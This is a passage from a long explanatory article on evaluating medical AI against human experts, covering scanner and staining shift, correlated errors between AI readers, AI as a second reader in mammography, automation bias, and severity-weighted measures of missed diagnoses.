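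Tests closer to diagnosis are more encouraging. *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation* tested seven AI models on sarcomas, a rare and varied group of tumours, while varying the staining and the scanner. Several foundation models still performed well, particularly when the training data included a few slides with different staining. In an international contest to grade prostate cancer, the winning programs scored above 0.93 for agreement with the reference grades, where 1 is perfect. Ebbert and Della Corte report that the contest's programs scored 0.862 and 0.868 on outside cases from the US and Europe, a clear but moderate drop.

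There is less evidence about commercial pathology products, and Bani notes that only a minority have peer-reviewed external validation. Regulatory clearance establishes that a product is safe and performs as intended within a defined use, which may not cover a particular laboratory's stains and scanner. Bani also cites a good result from practice, in which software for finding small tumour deposits in lymph nodes reduced extra staining tests and costs without missing any metastases. A product can evidently work well in the laboratory that adopted it, but this doesn't show how it would perform on another laboratory's slides or with a new scanner.

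Pathologists might also do worse on unfamiliar images, and a fair comparison would have to measure this. Ebbert and Della Corte cite studies in which pathologists agreed only moderately on prostate cancer grades (a kappa of 0.43 to 0.67, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), so human readings vary too. Two teams, Swiderska-Chadaj and colleagues and Carloni and colleagues, had images of the same slides from more than one scanner, but neither had pathologists read the different versions. Their results show that a change of scanner can affect an AI, but not whether it would affect pathologists less. Pathologists probably cope better than an AI with a change of colour, since they can still recognise the shapes of cells and glands, but blur or lost detail could affect them as well.

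A laboratory can partly measure this dependence itself. Bani recommends keeping a small set of local slides that covers the usual range of staining, thickness, scanners and flaws, and running the software on it before deployment and after every major change. When a new scanner arrives, the laboratory could scan these slides on both machines and count how many of the software's answers change at its operating point. Its pathologists could also read both versions, some weeks apart so that they don't remember the cases. The laboratory can count the changes without a reference standard, but it would need one to know which of two conflicting answers was right.

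## Do the errors fall on the same cases?

Patients often depend on more than one reader. Many European screening programmes have two radiologists read every mammogram, a patient can ask another hospital for a second opinion, and a hospital can add AI as an extra reader. Another reader helps less when the readers' errors are correlated, meaning they fall on the same cases more often than they would by chance. Headline accuracy doesn't measure this correlation, because it describes one reader at a time.

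### One model in a hundred hospitals

Suppose 100 hospitals each see one patient with the same unusual form of a disease. If each hospital's expert has a 10% chance of missing it, independently of the others, the experts will miss it in about 10 patients. The standard deviation is 3, and the chance that they miss it in more than 20 is below one in 1,000.

Now suppose that all 100 hospitals use the same AI, which has a 10% chance of having a blind spot for this form of the disease. It will miss either none of the patients or all 100. The expected number of misses is still 10, but the standard deviation is 30. The AI and the experts have the same expected accuracy, but only the AI could plausibly miss every patient.

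Real errors fall between these extremes. Experts learn from the same textbooks and find some of the same cases hard, and an AI with a weakness will usually still catch some of the patients affected. If n hospitals each have a miss rate p, and the misses at any two hospitals have a correlation of r, then

standard deviation of the number missed = √(n × p × (1 − p) × (1 + (n − 1) × r))

With 100 hospitals and a miss rate of 10%, the standard deviation of the number of misses is 3 when r, the correlation between hospitals' misses, is 0, and 30 when r is 1. When r is 0.1, it is 9.9, so even a weak correlation more than triples the spread.

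Using one model everywhere also has an advantage. Once one hospital discovers the blind spot, the developer may be able to fix it for all 100, which is easier than retraining 100 experts. But until then, a second opinion from another hospital with the same software is useless. Two copies of the AI would both miss the disease 10% of the time, compared with 1% for two independent experts.

### Does it help to use several models?

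Hospitals could buy from different companies, but research on language models suggests that this may add less variety than they expect. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared models' answers to thousands of multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. For each pair of models, they took the questions that both got wrong and counted how often the two gave the same wrong answer:

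| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected if models picked wrong answers at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer more often if they were more accurate. On Helm, the researchers' regression implies a rate of about 60% for two models of average accuracy from different companies, and about 74% if each model is one standard deviation more accurate. Coming from the same company added only two percentage points. On Hugging Face, accuracy made less difference, while a shared company and a shared underlying design each added about seven points.

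Two models on HELM, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X v3, gave the same wrong answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong. The researchers knew of no public connection between them. A buyer who used one to check the other would have gained almost nothing.

These figures measure whether two models give the same answer when both are wrong, not how often both are wrong. For a yes-or-no diagnosis, two wrong readers always give the same answer, so only how often both are wrong matters. When there are many possible diagnoses, it also matters whether their wrong answers match, because a disagreement can prompt someone to look again. Kim and colleagues also had some models grade others. The graders accepted wrong answers that they would also have given, which inflated the scores of less accurate models.

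*Agentic retrieval-augmented reasoning reshapes collective reliability under model variability* (Farajiamiri, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) tested 34 language models on 169 multiple-choice radiology questions. The models answered each question once on their own and once with a short report that software had compiled from a radiology reference work. Every model got the same report.

| | Without the report | With the report |
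|---|---|---|
| Average share of models that were right | 74% | 81% |
| Median share of models that chose the most common answer | 85% | 97% |
| Questions the best single model got right | 148 | 154 |
| Questions on which the most common answer was right | 153 | 149 |

Without the report, a vote among the 34 models would have beaten every individual model, because some of their errors cancelled out. With the report, the average model improved by seven points, but the vote did not improve, and three individual models beat it. The vote's loss of four questions could be due to chance.

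The report usually led the models towards the right answer. But on 11 questions, the models increasingly agreed on a wrong one, and on at least one question, the share of models that were right fell by 79 percentage points. A doctor who saw nearly all the models agree on such a question would have had little reason to doubt them.

Shared training data can also lead models to make the same errors. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) analyses what happens when a rare group is missing from the data that several models learn from. If one form of a disease makes up one in 1,000 cases, a random training set of 1,000 cases has a 37% chance (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) of containing none of that form. Every model trained on that set may then miss it. If three models each learn from a separate random set of 1,000 cases, the chance that all three sets lack that form is 5%.

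Training another model on the same data helps when the first failure came from chance in the training process, such as the random numbers a network starts with. But Cohen and colleagues prove that in the worst case only more data will help, because nothing in the existing data distinguishes the rare group. Two X-ray products trained on the same public collection could therefore fail on the same rare group.

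### Hard cases and shared weaknesses

Readers can also make the same errors simply because some cases are hard. Suppose 80% of cases are easy and 20% are hard, and two readers each miss 2.5% of the easy cases and 40% of the hard ones. Each reader misses 10% overall. Even if their errors are independent within each group, they miss the same case 3.25% of the time, more than three times the 1% expected if their errors were independent across all cases.

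*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) raises this objection to earlier work, including the study by Kim and colleagues. Jo, Garg and Raghavan reanalysed the two leaderboards with a statistical model that also estimates each item's difficulty. Much of the excess agreement disappeared, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative.

This doesn't settle the matter, because the analysis estimates difficulty from the models' own errors. If all the models share a weakness, the questions that expose it will look hard, and the shared weakness will be mistaken for difficulty. When Jo and colleagues analyzed only OpenAI's models, they found almost no correlation among them. As they added other companies' models, a correlation among the OpenAI models appeared. They also prove that a flexible enough baseline can explain any pattern of agreement. They conclude that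 they can't tell whether the Helm models share weaknesses or merely fail on the same hard questions.

A hospital can estimate how many patients two readers will both miss without knowing why, but the reason matters when it looks for a remedy. If the disease barely shows on an X-ray, a different company's software is unlikely to help and the patient needs another test. If the models have the same gap in their training data, a model trained on other data might find the disease.

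### How much a second reader adds

Suppose two readers miss shares a and b of diseased cases, and r is the correlation between their misses. Then

share that both miss = a × b + r × √(a × (1 − a) × b × (1 − b))

The first part is what independent readers would both miss, and the second is what the correlation adds. If each reader misses 10%, the formula reduces to 0.01 + 0.09r:

| Correlation | Both miss | Share of the first reader's misses that the second finds |
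|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 90% |
| 0.25 | 3.25% | 67.5% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 45% |
| 1 | 10% | 0% |

In the example with easy and hard cases, the two readers' errors have a correlation of 0.25. If the correlation were 0.5, the pair would miss more than five times as many patients as it would with independent errors, even though each reader's accuracy would not change.

The effect on patients also depends on what the hospital does when the readers disagree. If either reader can recall a patient for more tests, the pair misses only the patients that both miss. If both have to agree on a recall, the pair misses every patient that either one misses. Under this second rule, two readers who each miss 10% together miss 19% when their errors are independent and 14.5% when the correlation is 0.5. Correlated errors therefore lead to more missed patients when either reader can order a recall, but fewer when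 both have to agree.

The same formula works for false alarms, but here it is worse for the readers' errors to differ. Under the "either" rule, two readers who raise different false alarms will recall more healthy patients than two who raise the same ones. Many screening programmes use neither rule and send disagreements to arbitration, where other readers decide the case or the original two settle it by discussion.

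### Radiologists and AI on 42,000 mammograms

A large Dutch study shows that the separate sensitivities of two readers can be a poor description of how they perform as a pair. In *AI as an independent second reader*, Van Winkel, Peters and colleagues (2025) ran the AI system Transpara on 42,236 mammograms from the national screening programme and used the country's cancer registry to follow the women for four years. The positive cases included 291 cancers detected at screening, 102 interval cancers (diagnosed between two screening rounds) and 187 cancers diagnosed later. According to *AI Strengthens Population Breast Screening*, the team set the AI's operating point to match the first radiologist's recall rate.

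In *Large Mammography Study Affirms Value of AI in Breast Cancer Detection*, Hall (2025) reports that the first radiologist alone found 46.9% of the cancers, the AI alone found 48.6%, and the two together found 60.2%. The figures are low because the total includes cancers that appeared years after the mammogram.

If either reader could trigger a recall, the two separate results would not be enough to work out how many cancers the pair would find. The pair could have found as few as 48.6% of the cancers, if the AI found every one the radiologist did, or as many as 95.5%, if they found none of the same ones. If their errors were independent, 27.3% of the cancers (0.531 × 0.514) would have been missed by both. The actual figure was 39.8%, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.50 between their errors.

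This calculation is valid only under the "either" rule, which the team appears to have used, judging by the study's false alarms. The radiologist alone raised false alarms for 2.3% of healthy women and the pair for 4.2%. The rate would nearly double if two readers with similar recall rates rarely raised the same false alarm and neither could overrule the other. Arbitration would probably have removed many of the extra recalls. Van Winkel and colleagues say that programmes would need arbitration because recalls rose from 2.9% under ordinary double reading to 5.0%.

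The published percentages also make it possible to work out the overlap for cancers diagnosed at different times:

| | Cancers | Radiologist found | AI found | At least one found | Both missed | Both missed if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 580 | 272 | 282 | 349 | 231 | 158 |
| Detected at screening | 291 | 261 | 221 | 282 | 9 | 7 |
| Diagnosed later | 289 | 11 | 61 | 67 | 222 | 219 |

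The AI found 205 of the 272 cancers that the radiologist also found (75%), but only 77 of the 308 that the radiologist missed (25%). A hospital that knew only the AI's overall sensitivity of 48.6% might have expected it to catch about half of the radiologist's misses.

Within each of the two groups, the errors were close to independent. Nearly all the overlap came from the cancers diagnosed later, many of which were probably invisible or absent when the women had their mammograms. Jo and colleagues warn about this pattern. The test is imperfect, though, because cancers entered the "detected at screening" group only if the programme's radiologists had found them, so the groups partly reflect the radiologists' own errors.

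The Dutch pair of radiologist and AI also did better than the usual two radiologists, who found 51.7% of the cancers. But this isn't a like-for-like comparison, because the two radiologists' result came after they had settled their disagreements by consensus. Warren and colleagues, whose British study put Google's AI in place of the second human reader, measured both arrangements before and after arbitration:

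| | Two human readers | One human reader and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity if either can recall | 55.7% | 65.4% |
| Specificity if either can recall | 91.3% | 88.2% |
| Sensitivity after arbitration | 48.0% | 49.2% |
| Specificity after arbitration | 96.5% | 96.8% |

The AI's contribution to sensitivity fell from almost 10 points to about one, which was within the margin of error. The arbitrators rejected the AI's recall for 93 women who had cancer or developed it later. Experts had marked the cancer's position for 84 of them, and in 36 of those cases, the AI had flagged the woman but not marked the cancer. So the AI was right only by chance about some of the cancers it "found" under the "either" rule. In 24 other cases, it had correctly marked the cancer and nothing else, and the arbitrators still overruled it.

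*Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (Sossavi, Roy and Molière, 2026), a review of 13 studies with about a million screening examinations, also found that recalls depended on the arbitration rule and the AI's threshold. In one German study that simulated the "either" rule, the recall rate was 25.5%, compared with 13.4% for ordinary double reading, and both found the same number of cancers.

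Two readers with the same sensitivity can still complement each other if they find different cancers. *Population-wide evaluation of artificial intelligence and radiologist assessment of screening mammograms*, a Danish study, compared the first radiologists with an AI set to match their average specificity. Their sensitivities were almost equal: of 2,033 cancers, the radiologists found 1,291 and the AI found 1,273. But the AI found 117 interval cancers and the radiologists found 39, while the radiologists found 96 more of the cancers detected at screening than the AI did.

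Less is known about which cancers AI and radiologists each tend to miss. Van Winkel, Sechopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *An Exploration of Discrepant Recalls Between AI and Human Readers*, examined 26 cancers on which an AI and at least one radiologist had disagreed. The 15 cancers that the AI missed had a median size of 9 mm, compared with 21 mm for the 11 that a radiologist missed. If this difference is real, the AI could catch some large cancers that radiologists overlook, but 26 cancers from specially selected test sets are too few to establish this.

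### When the radiologist sees the AI's answer

In the Dutch and Danish studies, the radiologists read the mammograms without seeing the AI's answers. Many products instead mark suspicious areas on the image while the radiologist is reading it. This can create automation bias, a tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. A radiologist who would have found a cancer without the software may stop looking when it marks nothing, so both miss the cancer.

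In a study published in *Radiology* in July 2026, Taib and colleagues had experienced readers interpret 60 mammograms with and without AI. The AI had missed a cancer on 14 of them. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) reports that the median reader's sensitivity on those 14 was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. The share of the AI's misses that the median reader also missed therefore roughly doubled, from 29% to 61%.

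The AI's false alarms did not mislead the readers in the same way. On 14 mammograms that the AI had wrongly flagged, the readers' median specificity was 21% without the AI and 39% with it. The low specificity without the AI suggests that these mammograms also looked suspicious to people, so the readers were making many of the same errors as the AI without its influence.

The researchers also tracked the readers' eyes. When the AI had missed the cancer, readers made 0.44 fixations per second with the AI and 0.47 without it. The researchers take this as a sign that readers searched less thoroughly with the AI. That may be right, but the difference is small compared with the 32-point fall in sensitivity. Readers may also have looked at the cancer and dismissed it because the AI had not marked it.

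An AI can be worth using even if readers do worse on the cancers it misses, provided it helps them enough on the rest. Suppose it misses 10% of cancers and readers' sensitivity on those falls by 32 points. That lowers overall sensitivity by 3.2 points, so the AI would have to raise readers' sensitivity on the other 90% by about 3.6 points to make up for it. With the same 32-point fall, an AI that misses 30% would have to raise sensitivity on the other 70% by almost 14 points. A reader who already finds nearly all of those cancers can't improve that much.

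The study was small and used one company's software, and its readers had little experience of working with AI. With more experience, they might learn to distrust unmarked images or come to rely on the software more. *Automation bias in action*, the study's conference abstract, recommends considering the effect of missed cancers when setting the AI's threshold. A lower threshold would replace some misses with false alarms, which these readers handled better.

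An earlier experiment, announced by the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA, 2023), also found that radiologists' accuracy dropped sharply when they saw wrong ratings that supposedly came from an AI. But Harvard Medical School's *Does AI Help or Hurt Human Radiologists' Performance?* describes research in which AI help made some radiologists better and others worse. An average effect near zero could therefore hide harm to some radiologists' patients.

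Seeing an AI's answers can also make people's errors less alike. *Predictive AI Can Support Human Learning while Preserving Error Diversity* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with medical students at a Chinese teaching hospital who had no experience reading scans. After a lecture and a short training workshop, the students judged whether nodules on 30 lung scans were cancerous. The AI was right on 25.

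In the first experiment, 336 students had the AI's input during the workshop, during the test, during both or not at all. The researchers then simulated committees of three students who decided by majority vote:

| When students had AI | Average student's accuracy | Committee's accuracy | Committee's accuracy if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 68% | 70% | 76% |
| Workshop only | 71% | 73% | 80% |
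| Test only | 75% | 83% | 85% |
| Both | 81% | 89% | 91% |

Without AI, forming a committee raised accuracy by only two points, because the students tended to misjudge the same scans. When students used AI during the test, forming a committee raised accuracy by eight points, bringing it much closer to the level expected if their errors were independent. Using AI only in the workshop made the average student more accurate but left the committee slightly further from that benchmark.

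The researchers also counted how many of the 83 other students in a group shared each error. The average was 47 without AI and 26 with AI during the test. Students with AI made fewer errors, which explains part of this drop, but that alone would have lowered the number expected by chance only from about 27 to 21. The AI seems to have corrected mistakes that many beginners make. The students did not simply copy it, since they disagreed with it about two thirds of the time when it was wrong.

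Higher accuracy again came with more missed cancers. Students who had AI only during the test were seven points more accurate than those who never had it because they raised fewer false alarms, but their sensitivity was nine points lower.

In the second experiment, with 240 students, one group used AI for the first 15 scans and then worked alone. On the last 15, its committees were right 93% of the time, compared with 82% for committees of students who had never used AI. The AI group had evidently learned something, but its members still shared errors. If their errors had been independent, their committees would have been wrong 4% of the time instead of 7%.

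These results don't contradict the mammography study, because the tasks were different. The lung software outlined a nodule and gave a probability of cancer, so the students always had something to examine and could disagree with the number. When the mammography software missed a cancer, it left no mark there for the radiologists to question. This may explain why one AI reduced shared errors and the other increased them. But the readers' experience also differed between the studies, so a direct test would have to show the same readers both kinds of output.

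## How serious are the misses?

A hospital can know how many patients its readers will miss in total without knowing how much harm those misses will do. A patient whose worn knee joint goes unreported will probably be fine, but one whose collapsed lung goes unreported could die. Overall accuracy counts each miss as one error. Researchers can account for the difference with severity weights, which set how much one kind of error counts relative to another.

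### A ranking that reverses

In the first section's hypothetical set of 10,000 scans, the AI made fewer errors than the experts but missed more of the dangerous cases. Suppose a false alarm costs 1, a missed mild case costs 5 and a missed dangerous case costs 100. Multiplying each count by its weight gives the total cost:

| Error | Weight | Experts' errors | Experts' cost | AI's errors | AI's cost |
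|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False alarm | 1 | 540 | 540 | 360 | 360 |
| Missed mild case | 5 | 90 | 450 | 45 | 225 |
| Missed dangerous case | 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 40 | 4,000 |
| Total | | 640 | 1,990 | 445 | 4,585 |

The AI makes 30% fewer errors, but they cost more than twice as much.

Nobody can show that a missed dangerous case is exactly as bad as 100 false alarms, but the choice between the AI and the experts doesn't need that precision. The AI avoids 180 false alarms and 45 missed mild cases, and in exchange it misses 30 more dangerous cases. If m is the weight of a missed mild case and d the weight of a missed dangerous one, the AI is better only when 30d is less than 180 + 45m, or

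d < 6 + 1.5m

With m = 5, the experts rank above the AI when d is greater than 13.5. Someone who thinks a missed dangerous case is as bad as 20 false alarms would therefore choose the experts, and so would someone who thinks it is as bad as 500.

The turning point also depends on the patients. It falls from 13.5 to about 2 at the second hospital in the section on distribution shift, where half of the diseased patients had the dangerous form.

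### The same number of misses, but worse ones

A Danish study led by Louis Lind Plesner, *Using AI to Identify Unremarkable Chest Radiographs for Automatic Reporting* (2024), compared an AI and radiologists that missed the same number of patients. The team collected 1,961 chest X-rays from four hospitals, and two chest radiologists judged 1,231 of them abnormal. The hospitals' original reports had passed 158 of these as unremarkable, a sensitivity of 87.2%. The team set a commercial AI's operating point so that it also missed 158. A chest radiologist then graded every miss without knowing whether it came from the AI or a report. RSNA's *AI Can Help Rule Out Abnormal Pathology on Chest X-rays* (2024) gives the definitions of the grades:

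| Grade | What the grader would have done | Missed by reports | Missed by AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | Called the referring doctor, checked the patient's file or asked for follow-up images | 14 | 27 |
| Clinically significant | Reported the finding and expected someone to act on it | 44 | 51 |
| Clinically insignificant | Reported the finding and expected no action | 100 | 80 |

The AI's misses were more serious overall than the experts' under any weighting that counts worse grades more heavily. Both had the same total number of misses, but the AI had more critical misses and more that were at least clinically significant (78 against 58). However, when each grade was compared separately, only the difference in critical misses was statistically significant, and the comparison leaves out false alarms.

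Plesner attributes this to radiologists interpreting an X-ray in light of the patient's situation, which the AI doesn't know. That is plausible, but the study didn't test it. Radiologists may also have seen some of the 100 insignificant findings and left them out of their reports on purpose. In that case, their real sensitivity was higher than 87.2%, and the team matched the AI to too low a standard.

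A more cautious operating point avoids the extra critical misses, but the AI then clears fewer normal X-rays. At a sensitivity of 95.4% or higher, the AI had no more critical misses than the reports. It cleared 52.7% of the normal X-rays at 98% sensitivity and 24.5% at 99.9%. In an earlier study by the same group, *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI*, the AI cleared 28% of the normal X-rays and missed one of 617 critical ones, while radiologists' reports missed 39 of 597. The AI's misses were therefore more serious than the reports' in one study and less serious in the other, probably in large part because of the operating point.

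### As many errors as experts, but more serious ones

Doctors treat multiple myeloma, a bone marrow cancer, with a succession of drugs over many years, so each decision depends on a long medical record. Moll, Lübberstedt and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records*, tested an AI on questions about such records. They assembled the files of 811 patients at a Munich university hospital and sampled 100 for the main test, with five questions each. The easiest questions, such as whether the patient is taking a certain drug, needed one document. The hardest, such as whether the patient is eligible for a stem cell transplant, needed several documents and a set of criteria.

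Two of four oncologists answered each question independently, and a senior haematologist settled their disagreements. The team dropped 31 questions that the experts couldn't answer from the records, leaving 469. The AI, a language model that searches the records in several steps, agreed with the experts' consensus 79.6% of the time, averaged over ten runs. The same model scored 75.8% when given as much of the record as would fit at once.

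The haematologist then graded the 115 answers from the AI's worst run that differed from the consensus. In 39 cases both answers were defensible, and in 11 the AI was right and the consensus was wrong. Another six answers were partly correct, and in two cases the system produced no valid answer. The remaining 57 were errors, or 12.2% of the questions. The oncologists had disagreed with each other on 64 questions, or 13.6%, not counting differences in wording, level of detail and the like.

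| | AI's errors | Experts' disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Clinically significant | 33 (58%) | 12 (19%) |
| Clinically insignificant | 24 (42%) | 52 (81%) |
| Total | 57 | 64 |

An AI error counted as clinically significant if a doctor relying on it would be expected to manage the patient differently. A similar test applied to disagreements. Measured by the totals, the AI was about as reliable as the experts, but its errors were three times as likely to be clinically significant.

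However, a disagreement between two oncologists differs from an error against their consensus, because usually only one of them is wrong. The 64 disagreements would then amount to 32 errors for each oncologist, or 6.8% of the questions, and the 12 significant disagreements to six significant errors each, or 1.3%. The AI's error rate was 12.2% overall and 7.0% for significant errors. By this count, it made more than five times as many significant errors as a typical oncologist.

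The comparison also favours the experts in one way. If both oncologists gave the same wrong answer, that answer became the reference standard and the study counted no disagreement. Some of the 11 wrong consensus answers may have arisen this way. But even if all 11 were serious errors by both readers, each reader would have made 17 serious errors, compared with 33 for the AI.

The grading is a bigger concern. One haematologist wrote the questions, settled the disagreements and graded the errors, knowing which answers came from the AI. An oncologist who had not seen the grades regraded 46 of the 115 answers, and the two agreed well (a kappa of 0.80 with the categories merged into three levels). However, the oncologist was also one of the four who had answered the questions, and nobody regraded the experts' disagreements. Still, about 22 of the AI's 33 serious errors would have to be misgraded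 to bring its share of serious errors down to the experts' 19%, which seems unlikely given how well the two graders agreed.

The study also shows that accuracy can be a poor guide to where serious errors fall:

| Questions | Number | AI differed from consensus | Clinically significant errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| One document | 200 | 33 (16.5%) | 14 (7.0%) |
| Several documents or dates | 179 | 46 (25.7%) | 12 (6.7%) |
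| Several documents and a set of criteria | 90 | 36 (40.0%) | 7 (7.8%) |

Serious errors were about as common on the simple questions as on the hard ones, but a hospital that looked only at agreement might let the AI handle the simple questions unsupervised and have a doctor check the hard ones. Moll and colleagues found that errors on the simple questions came mostly from the search missing relevant documents, which better search tools might fix. They used an open model small enough to run inside the hospital, and a stronger model might make fewer errors of both kinds.

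### Errors of omission

Advice can harm a patient by including something wrong or by leaving out something the patient needs. NOHARM, a benchmark that measures both, is built from 100 real consultations at Stanford Health Care in which a primary care doctor asked a specialist for written advice. Researchers listed 4,249 things a doctor might plausibly do in these cases, such as order a test or start a drug, and three physicians rated each one.

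Each action is rated from 1 to 9. A 9 means that omitting the action could cause severe harm, and a 1 means that taking it could cause severe harm. Similarly, 8 and 2 indicate moderate harm, and 7 and 3 indicate mild harm. Ratings from 4 to 6 are for actions of uncertain value.

The team tested 20 language models and four AI tools made for clinicians. Following a system's advice exactly, and doing nothing else, could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. Doing nothing could have caused severe harm in 37% of cases, so even the worst system's advice was safer than inaction. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. These percentages describe potential harm in selected cases, and the team warns against reading them as rates of actual injury.

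NOHARM's main score is a severity-weighted version of F1, the score behind the CheXNet claim. Mild, moderate and severe harms have weights of 1, 8 and 24. Suppose a patient needs seven actions, and omitting them could cause severe harm in one case, moderate harm in two and mild harm in four. The weights add up to 24 + 16 + 4 = 44. An answer that omits only the action with the highest weight covers six of the seven (86%), but its weighted recall is 20/44, or 45%. If it instead omits only the four with the lowest weight, it covers three of the seven (43%), but its weighted recall is 40/44, or 91%.

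Omissions are prominent partly because the test is strict. The grading software often counts an action as left out when the answer implies it but doesn't state it. Many of the omissions were about counselling and follow-up, which a doctor who reads the advice might do anyway. The score counts a recommendation only if it matches something on the list, so a harmful suggestion that nobody anticipated can go uncounted.

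This second weakness is common in tests that use checklists. In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) inserted single errors, such as a wrong dose, into AI answers and scored the original and altered answers with the checklists of three medical benchmarks. The most common result was an unchanged score. Clinicians agreed strongly that dosage errors could change a patient's care, but the checklists were especially bad at detecting them.

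Without a checklist, however, omissions are hard to find. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) studied software that writes up consultations for doctors. In three earlier audits of notes written by such software, omissions made up 54% to 86.3% of errors. Fox and colleagues gave AI graders pairs of notes, one complete and one with a planted error. The graders scored the flawed note lower in 79% to 94% of pairs when the error was an addition or alteration, but in only 50% to 63% when it was an omission (guessing would give 50%). The graders did better when they first listed the facts from the consultation and then looked for each one in the note, but still detected only 25% to 37% of the notes with omissions.

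A score that penalizes omissions also favors long lists of tests. NOHARM's physicians rated only medical harm and were told to ignore cost. *Care recommendations by large language models were associated with higher healthcare costs* (Cheng, 2026) reports that across 200 cases, the tests and referrals recommended by language models cost 3.2 times as much as the physicians' choices. Extra tests also produce false alarms, so a hospital that doesn't count extra tests against a system will overrate one that orders too many.

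### When severity favours the AI

Counting severity made the AI look worse in the myeloma study, but it had the opposite effect in NOHARM's trial with physicians. The team recruited 101 generalists and gave each six of the benchmark's cases. The physicians wrote plans for two cases with ordinary references and web searches but no AI, two with access to OpenAI's GPT-5.4, and two with any resource they liked. The order varied between physicians, and the same software graded all the plans with the same severity weights.

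Physicians scored higher with AI than with ordinary references, but many AI systems working alone scored higher still. In the transcripts, GPT-5.4 had often made appropriate recommendations that the physicians left out of their plans. Plans that included everything it suggested would have scored higher than both the physicians' original plans and GPT-5.4's answers, so the physicians had evidently thought of useful things that the AI had not.

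The AI's lead might be smaller in a clinic. The physicians were generalists answering questions that a primary care doctor had thought worth sending to a specialist, and doctors tend to write short notes. Some may not have seen counselling and follow-up as part of the task, although their instructions asked for a complete answer. But language models also had to be asked for completeness to do their best, and the physicians and AI systems received nearly identical instructions. The result is good evidence that severity weighting doesn't automatically favour people, at least when the alternative to the AI is a generalist working alone.

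Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations*, found a similar pattern in a smaller study at Google. Nine primary care physicians wrote plans for 200 invented cases, then revised them after seeing an AI's recommendations. The share of plans that followed clinical guidance rose from 50.5% to 70.0%, mostly because the physicians left out less. "Major deviations", such as an unsafe dose or a missed sign of a life-threatening condition, fell from four plans (2.0%) to two (1.0%). With so few cases, we can't conclude much about whether AI prevents the most dangerous errors.

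### How far do raters agree?

A severity-weighted score is only as reliable as the severity grades used to calculate it. In Farrow and colleagues' study, pairs of clinical reviewers judged whether each planted error would change a patient's diagnosis or treatment, and they agreed on only 69% of the errors. Agreement rose to 84% after excluding four types of error that affect care less directly, such as an invented citation or too much confidence in a diagnosis.

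NOHARM's raters appear to agree much better, with 95.5% of the appropriate and inappropriate actions meeting the team's standard for agreement. But that standard allows ratings of 7, 8 and 9 for the same action, which stand for mild, moderate and severe harm if a doctor fails to take it. The 95.5% therefore shows that the physicians agreed on what a doctor should do, but it is weaker evidence that they agreed on how harmful it would be not to do it. Moderate harm has a weight of 8 and severe harm a weight of 24, so rating an action 9 instead of 8 triples the weight of an error.

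Written definitions help graders agree on how important a detail is. Two AI models that graded details in Fox and colleagues' study without definitions agreed barely more than they would have by chance (a kappa of 0.18). Another pair with written definitions reached 0.66, although they graded a different set of details. When two clinicians used the definitions to regrade separate samples, 25 of their 32 grades matched the originals and the other seven were one grade away.

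Researchers also need a rule for when raters disagree, and two studies of identical errors could report very different rates of severe harm depending on the rule. In NOHARM, an error counts as severe only if all three raters call it severe, and otherwise it is moved down a grade. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) instead used the more severe of two grades. Suppose each of three raters has a 70% chance of calling a borderline error severe, independently of the others. If all three had to agree, 34% of such errors would be graded severe, compared with 97% if one rater were enough.

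### Who should choose the weights?

NOHARM chose its weights of 1, 8 and 24 by trying many combinations and looking for a region where small changes hardly affected the ranking of the AI systems. It then used the lowest weights that met its target for stability. This makes the ranking dependable, but it doesn't show that one severe harm is as bad as 24 mild ones. Weights further from these could still produce a different ranking.

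The choice of weights can change the result. If a false alarm in the 10,000-scan example counts as mild harm, a missed mild case as moderate and a missed dangerous case as severe, the experts' total harm score under NOHARM's weights is 1,500 and the AI's is 1,680. The experts still do better, but by far less than with weights of 1, 5 and 100. If a missed dangerous case had a weight below 18, the AI would have the lower score.

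Some researchers avoid weights altogether. *Medical Fine-Tuning Reshapes, Not Reduces, Patient-Facing AI Risk* (2026) grades AI answers from 0 to 5, where telling a patient to stop taking insulin is a 5, and gives each answer the grade of its worst error. It doesn't add grades together because they rank errors without measuring how much worse one is than another. This works well for flagging dangerous answers. But a hospital comparing an AI that makes a few severe errors with experts who make many moderate ones still has to decide how many moderate errors are as bad as one severe error.

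That decision is partly about facts and partly about values. Doctors and follow-up data can establish what usually happens after each kind of miss, including how fast tumours missed in cancer screening grow. They can also establish what a false alarm leads to, which may be a second scan at one hospital and an operation at another. But the patients who would have either the operation or the cancer, and the hospital or health service that answers to them, should decide how many unnecessary operations are acceptable to find one more cancer. Calculating net benefit, a measure that weighs false positives against true positives, requires the same judgment.

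The company selling the AI shouldn't choose the weights, and nobody should choose them after seeing the results, because some choice of weights can often make either side win. The people grading the errors also shouldn't know whether the AI or an expert made them. In a study of radiology questions by Farajiamiri and colleagues, for example, two radiologists and a radiology trainee graded the severity of wrong answers without knowing how the models had performed.

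Patients and doctors will rarely agree on exactly how many false alarms are as bad as one missed dangerous case, but they may agree on a range. A hospital can then calculate the turning point, as in the 10,000-scan example, and check whether it falls inside that range. If the agreed range is 50 to 500, a turning point of 13.5 falls below it, so the experts are the better choice. If the turning point were 200, the hospital would have to narrow the range before it could say which was better.

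## Which measures should replace the headline number?

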